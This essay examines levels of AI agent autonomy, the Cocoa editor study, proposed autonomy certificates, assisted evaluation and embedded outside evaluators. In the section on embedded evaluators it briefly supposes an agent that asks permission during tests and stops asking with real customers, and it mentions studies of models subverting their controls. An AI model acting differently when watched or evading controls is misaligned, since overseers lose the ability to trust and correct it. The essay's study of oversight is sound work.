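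Feng's levels describe who does what, and most of the criticism concerns what they leave out. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil praise the clarity of the five roles but object that the scale gives a company no way to assess what an agent can do or what might happen if it goes wrong. They propose two scales, one for an agent's capability and one for the autonomy the company allows it. This is very close to Feng's own thesis, but it adds a procedure. A company first rates the agent's capability, which caps the autonomy it may grant, and then lowers the autonomy from that cap until the risk is acceptable.

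Zheng and colleagues differ from Feng on the cap. In their table, the simplest systems may act only when a person calls them, whereas Feng and his co-authors would let a limited agent run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Feng's position seems right, since companies routinely leave simple programs running unattended. Zheng and colleagues partly agree, since they also write that a less capable system can have more freedom within a tightly limited scope.

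*Mind The Gap* (2026) makes a broader objection without naming Feng. It calls treating autonomy as a matter of degree a fallacy, and urges regulators to audit developers' specific decisions about which functions and outside services an agent can reach. Much of that falls under what Feng calls agency, which his essay defines but does not divide into levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) pairs an adapted version of his five levels of autonomy with five levels of agency. A risk assessor needs to know both whether a person must approve a payment (autonomy) and whether anyone can reverse it (agency).

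*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that a person using an agent at work may not have chosen its level and may not be accountable for the results. An employer could put an agent at level 4 and leave a junior employee to approve hundreds of actions a day. The scale would correctly describe that employee as an approver, but would not show that they had no say in the arrangement. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) describes Feng's levels as a decision about interface design for particular tasks, which does not cover sustained, self-directed behaviour. That is a fair account of their limits, because by Feng's definition an agent that starts its own projects has no user to give it a level.

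### Products that cover several levels

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents. They relied on public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They found that most of the agents operate across a range of levels. A chat product might be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and anywhere from 3 to 5 in its "deep research" mode. They placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, and warn that a user may not realise which requests will lead to real actions on the web.

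Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. Breeze operates at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing an agent, but the agent can run at level 5 once an automatic trigger starts it. HubSpot requires approvals by default, though customers can change this setting. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent in four products, including Breeze, even though an off switch is the one control the essay requires at level 5.

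A range as wide as 3 to 5 could mean that the products really vary that much, or that levels are hard to assign from documentation. Having two people rate the same products independently would help to settle which, and they could repeat the ratings after using the products for a day.

Some developers build the switching in deliberately. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype that helps to run a mine, in which each agent can suggest an action, act after approval, or automatically take actions from a list of reversible ones. The setting can differ for each agent and type of situation. Feng's level 4 similarly lets users choose which actions need their approval, so a level 4 agent would act very differently for a user who requires approval for every action than for one who requires it for none.

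### Cocoa, a level 2 agent for researchers

Feng had already built a system, Cocoa, in which users make this kind of choice at every step. He and Kevin Pu, of the University of Toronto, developed it with colleagues while both were interns at the Allen Institute for AI (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *Cocoa*). Cocoa puts an agent inside a document editor for scientists, and the essay lists it as an example of level 2.

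They began by interviewing nine PhD students about how they plan their research. The students wanted help with finding and understanding papers, but not with higher-level thinking. One said that when tinkering with ideas, "the process is as helpful as the final result".

Suppose a scientist has written in her notes, "How can AI agents ask people for feedback?" She highlights the question and calls the agent, which proposes several plans. She picks one, and its steps appear in her document as a bulleted list that she can edit like any other text. Each step has a switch that assigns it to her or to the agent. She assigns a broad search for topics to the agent and keeps the next step, choosing a few key papers.

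She can run the plan one step at a time or all at once. If she runs it all at once, the agent continues until it reaches a step assigned to her. The results of each step open in a side panel, where she can delete irrelevant papers and add ones the agent missed. Later steps use the corrected list.

She can also change the plan halfway through. For example, if the first results make her curious about the leading authors in the field, she can edit the next step to look for them. Cocoa then detects that the following step, a search for papers similar to her key papers, no longer makes sense, and replaces the remaining steps with new ones. In many other systems, the user approves a plan at the start and waits for the result, so she has to run the whole plan again if she changes her mind.

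### The lab study and the week of real use

Between October and December 2024, Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers in computer science and related fields. Each participant brought two open questions from their own work and worked on one with Cocoa and the other with a chat window beside an ordinary editor. Both interfaces used the same agent, with the same access to millions of papers. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the comparison between the interfaces is more relevant today than the quality of the answers.

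| Median rating out of 5 | Cocoa | Chat | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer towards something helpful | 4 | 3 | 0.005 |
| Ease of use | 4 | 4.5 | 1.000 |
| General utility | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat window. With Cocoa, participants spent less of the session just reading the agent's output (33.6%, compared with 54.1% with chat) and more of it working on the agent's results (15.2%, compared with 3.1%).

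Cocoa gave people more control, but they did not find the results more useful. The paper's claim that it did so without sacrificing ease of use is a little strong, because a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and the median slightly favoured chat. Feng ran the sessions, and participants could easily tell which system was new, so some may have rated it generously. The chat window also had no editable plan. Feng and his coauthors acknowledge that the study can't show which of Cocoa's features helped, and suggest testing versions with some features removed.

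The researchers also studied which steps people would keep for themselves. In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, including those Cocoa had assigned to the user by default. Some were curious to see what the agent would do, and one said they didn't have time to do any steps themselves.

Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on a project of their own, and kept more of the steps for themselves. They tended to keep close reading, running experiments, developing arguments and working out what was new in an idea. One often kept the final step because it concerned the project's main innovation, which they did not trust the agent to handle. Another said they would have given the agent more if they had still been exploring the topic. The evidence for this shift is mostly interviews and example plans from seven people who had agreed to come back, so it is suggestive at best.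 It is still more informative than the lab result, because bad answers had no consequences for participants in the lab.

### Who chose the level

Cocoa's developers built one set of controls, and participants used it in two ways. A person who gives every step to the agent and presses "Run all" collaborates little, although they can still pause the agent or edit the results. Cocoa stayed at level 2 throughout, because the essay defines levels by how an agent is *designed* to operate. But how much people were actually involved changed with the setting, the time available and the stage of the project, none of which the developers controlled.

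It seems more accurate to say that developers choose the controls and defaults, and users then choose how much autonomy the agent has in practice. The developer's choices still matter a great deal, because users can't take over a step in a product that doesn't let them, and the chat users rarely corrected the agent's output when they could only do so by writing another prompt. But an outsider can learn from a level 2 label only that the user could have stepped in, not whether they did. This will matter for the proposed certificates of an agent's highest level.

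Better models will probably change what users choose. The participant who didn't trust the agent with the main innovation might trust a newer one. But the PhD student who learned by tinkering would have the same reason to keep doing that work however good the agent became. The student's example is perhaps the best support in the Cocoa paper for treating autonomy and capability as separate questions.

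## Autonomy certificates, assisted evaluation and the CHI 2025 governance workshop

Anyone who buys an agent, or connects their own agent to it, has to rely on the developer's description of when it will stop and involve the user. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the five levels of autonomy, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body check this description. If the agent passed, the body would issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which the agent may run. The agent's metadata would include the certificate so that other developers and agents could read it.

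### How a developer would get a certificate

A certificate covers one agent, with a particular model, prompts and tools, in one setting. Suppose a company wants a level 4 certificate for an AI agent that books trips and asks the user to approve each payment. The company gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent on a private test deployment, along with an "autonomy case", its evidence that the agent behaves at level 4 and no higher.

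Feng and his co-authors model this case on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context. Both contain objectives, arguments that the developer has met them, evidence, and a statement of scope. For the travel agent, one objective might be that it never pays without approval. The evidence might be logs of test bookings, and the scope might exclude group travel. The certifying body then runs its own private tests against the objectives. It issues the certificate or asks the developer to revise the agent or improve the case.

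A developer could prepare both kinds of case together. Proof that an agent consults its user could strengthen a safety case but could not replace it, because an agent that always asks before paying can still propose bad payments.

The essay suggests that a government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue autonomy certificates. A company paid by the developers it certifies has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Feng and his co-authors do not describe a penalty for running an agent above its certified level or say who would detect it.

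### When the agent or its setting changes

A new model, prompt, tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains a tool for editing a database may need to ask for approval in new situations, and moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard creates new tasks to divide between it and the user. The developer then has to repeat the certification procedure, although the certifying body could speed it up for minor updates.

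This would be hard to apply to agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and skills as they work, because they might invalidate their certificates on the first day. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that permissions may also need to change even when the agent hasn't changed. Evaluators might clear a trading agent to place orders alone in normal markets, but in a crash it should perhaps need a person's approval for each one. Shajari proposes software that recalculates an agent's permissions as conditions change and blocks any order authorised under the old ones, but has so far tested it only with simulated trading. This approach suits a changing agent better than a certificate does, but a buyer would probably find it harder to understand than "level 4".

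### What certificates would be used for

Feng and his co-authors expect certificates to help testers direct their effort. Testers would concentrate on the parts of a level 4 or 5 agent that make long-term plans, and on the parts of a level 2 or 3 agent that control when it asks for feedback.

Certificates could also help developers combine agents, including those from different companies. If every agent in a system is at level 1, they all wait for instructions. If every agent is at level 5, they may communicate so little that nobody can easily steer the system or find out what went wrong. The essay recommends mixing levels, or using many level 2 agents that work together.

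The essay gives the example of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, which treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as generating revenue, as a sign of higher risk. Suppose a level 5 agent can make money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails because it needs approval. A framework might rate the level 5 agent as more dangerous, even though the two are about equally risky if a user can easily unblock the level 4 agent with one approval.

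This is a good argument against a simple pass-or-fail threshold. It also limits what a certificate can guarantee, because an approval step protects people only if the approver might refuse. A level 4 certificate would reassure a user who worries that the agent will spend money without permission, but it would do very little to stop a user who wants the agent to run a scam and will approve every step.

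### Assisted evaluation

Feng and his co-authors propose an "assisted evaluation" in which, unlike in an ordinary benchmark, a person or another AI stands by to help the agent and records any help given. The evaluators set a success threshold and first run the agent without help. If it reaches the threshold on every task, they rate it level 5. If it does not, the standby user approves or rejects actions, as a level 4 user would, then adds the feedback typical of level 3, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. The evaluators then use the record to assign a level. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so they can save money by starting at the level they expect.

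In this invented example, the threshold is 80% on every task, and the table gives the agent's score on its weakest task. After the first evaluation, the developer installs a better model and leaves the interaction design unchanged.

| Help from the user | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 82% |
| Approvals | 70% | Not needed |
| Approvals and consultation | 84% | Not needed |
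| Rating | Level 3 | Level 5 |

The developer intends the agent to involve its user as much as before, so the jump from level 3 to level 5 comes entirely from capability. This is awkward for Feng and his co-authors, who proposed the test because capability benchmarks alone cannot measure autonomy.

They could reply that the evaluators test the whole agent, including the points where it stops. If the agent could not continue until the user commented on its plan, it would fail the first round however good its model was. The better model can score 82% alone only because the agent carries on when nobody answers, so the certifying body has learned that the agent's design makes consultation optional. The record of what the agent asked for would be more useful to the evaluators than the score. Under the essay's proposal, a change of model also already requires a new certificate.

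This is a convincing defence of the level 5 rating, but it makes the level 3 rating look worse. The original agent also carried on when nobody answered, but did the work badly. If it were a travel agent, it might have booked the wrong flight without asking anyone. Yet a customer who saw "level 3" on its certificate would expect it to consult them.

A certificate has to state the most that an agent will do without its user, whereas an assisted evaluation measures the least help the agent needs to succeed. The two differ whenever an agent acts alone and fails, which is when its user would most want to have been involved. An assisted evaluation therefore can't verify a developer's claim by itself, although Feng and his co-authors present it as a way for the certifying body to do that. They could instead use it only to suggest which level a developer should argue for, and leave the proof to the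 autonomy case.

In a test for a ceiling, the standby user should be unhelpful, for example by ignoring the agent's questions or refusing its requests. The evaluators then count how often the agent goes ahead anyway. Even if 300 independent test bookings include no unapproved payment, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and that estimate assumes that real bookings resemble the tests. A payment system that rejects every transaction without the user's approval would be much stronger evidence, and evaluators could confirm that it does so by reading the code.

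### Reading the code instead

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to rate agents entirely from their code. They took ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for making agents, and ran none of them. Three researchers rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- the actions it can take
- the environment it runs in
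- how freely its component agents interact
- how it involves a person
- how easily someone can monitor it

Some of these ratings come directly from a setting in the code. For example, an AutoGen developer can set an agent to ask for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for how they involve a person.

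In the invented example, code inspection would give the same rating before and after the change of model, as it should if autonomy is a design decision. It could also show whether the agent waits for an answer. For example, an AutoGen agent that asks after every step will still continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.64. But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers had added their own tools. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. In two applications, one component agent involved a person while the others worked unsupervised, which makes a single rating misleading. Cihon and colleagues' concept of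 autonomy is also broader than Feng's, since it includes an agent's actions and environment.

Feng and his co-authors accept code inspection as a first check that takes few resources, but object that it misses how the user and agent interact. The objection holds for any agent whose model decides when to ask the user, because evaluators have to run the agent to see what it does. A certifying body would probably need to read the code to find the points where the agent is forced to stop, and run the agent to see how it behaves elsewhere.

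### Outside evaluators in 2026

Feng and his co-authors propose certificates but report no trial of one. One of the possible issuers they name is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR now works inside two leading developers, but it publishes reports on that work, which are quite different from certificates.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially, which would be a sensible rule for certifying bodies too.

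Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

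In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

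OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but agrees that it falls short of the promise. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

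Some of the arguments for this kind of access also count against the certificate procedure, in which outsiders test a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious problems can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. It also warns about models that can tell when they are being tested. This problem applies to certificates too, since an agent could ask permission throughout the private tests and stop asking once it has real customers.

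Embedded evaluators could not replace certificates, however. Thousands of companies could build agents on rented models, and no evaluator can put six people in each company for four months. Customers also can't learn from a report on how OpenAI trained a model whether a particular travel-booking agent pays without asking. A certifying body could still follow METR and Apollo, which negotiated the right to explain the limits of their work, by listing on each certificate the tools and situations nobody had tested. Such a certificate would be more useful than one that gave only an autonomy level.

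### The CHI 2025 workshop

Before the essay came out, Feng had helped organise a workshop on broader questions about who should govern AI and how. *Sociotechnical AI Governance* proposed the workshop as a one-day event at CHI 2025 in Yokohama. Feng and Rock Yuren Pang, another Washington PhD student, contributed equally to the proposal. Their co-organisers were Katharina Reinecke and Amy X. Zhang of Washington, Tzu-Sheng Kuo of Carnegie Mellon, Amy Winecoff of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Emily Tseng of Microsoft Research, David Gray Widder of Cornell Tech and Harini Suresh of Brown.

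The organisers use "sociotechnical" to mean treating technology and the people and organisations around it as one system. An approval button is technical, for instance, but whether it prevents mistakes also depends on how many requests an employee handles in a day. The organisers argued that research on governing data, models and computing power had neglected this social side.

The organisers planned for about 30 people to attend the workshop in person and 15 online, with a panel, a keynote, posters and group discussions. Microsoft's conference listing gives the date as Sunday 27 April 2025. On the workshop's website, STAIG@CHI'25, the organisers invited papers of up to four pages. One of these, *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025), examined where sociotechnical research on AI agrees and where it diverges. The organisers also planned a public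 collection of research questions and resources, possibly a report, and an online meeting three months after the workshop.

The workshop did not return under the same title at CHI 2026, whose alphabetical workshop list goes straight from "Social and Emotional Uses of AI" to "Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Responsible Design". A successor could have used a different title.

The proposal set out four themes, and the certificate idea addresses some of them much better than others.

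| Theme | Main question | What the certificate proposal offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Which risks should governance address first? | Risks for each level of autonomy, but no comparison with other risks |
| Identifying | Who should lead, and who should take part? | Three kinds of issuer, but no role for the public |
| Designing | What processes and tools would work in practice? | A procedure for issuing and renewing certificates |
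| Evaluating | How can anyone tell whether governance succeeds? | A test for agents, but none for whether certificates reduce harm |

The proposal already ties each certificate to an "operational environment", but the essay's examples are all software. Certificates could also cover social conditions, such as the working conditions of the people who approve an agent's actions. For example, a certifying body could certify an agent at level 4 only if each approver handles no more than 20 requests an hour. To choose that limit, it would have to study how quickly people stop reading what they approve.
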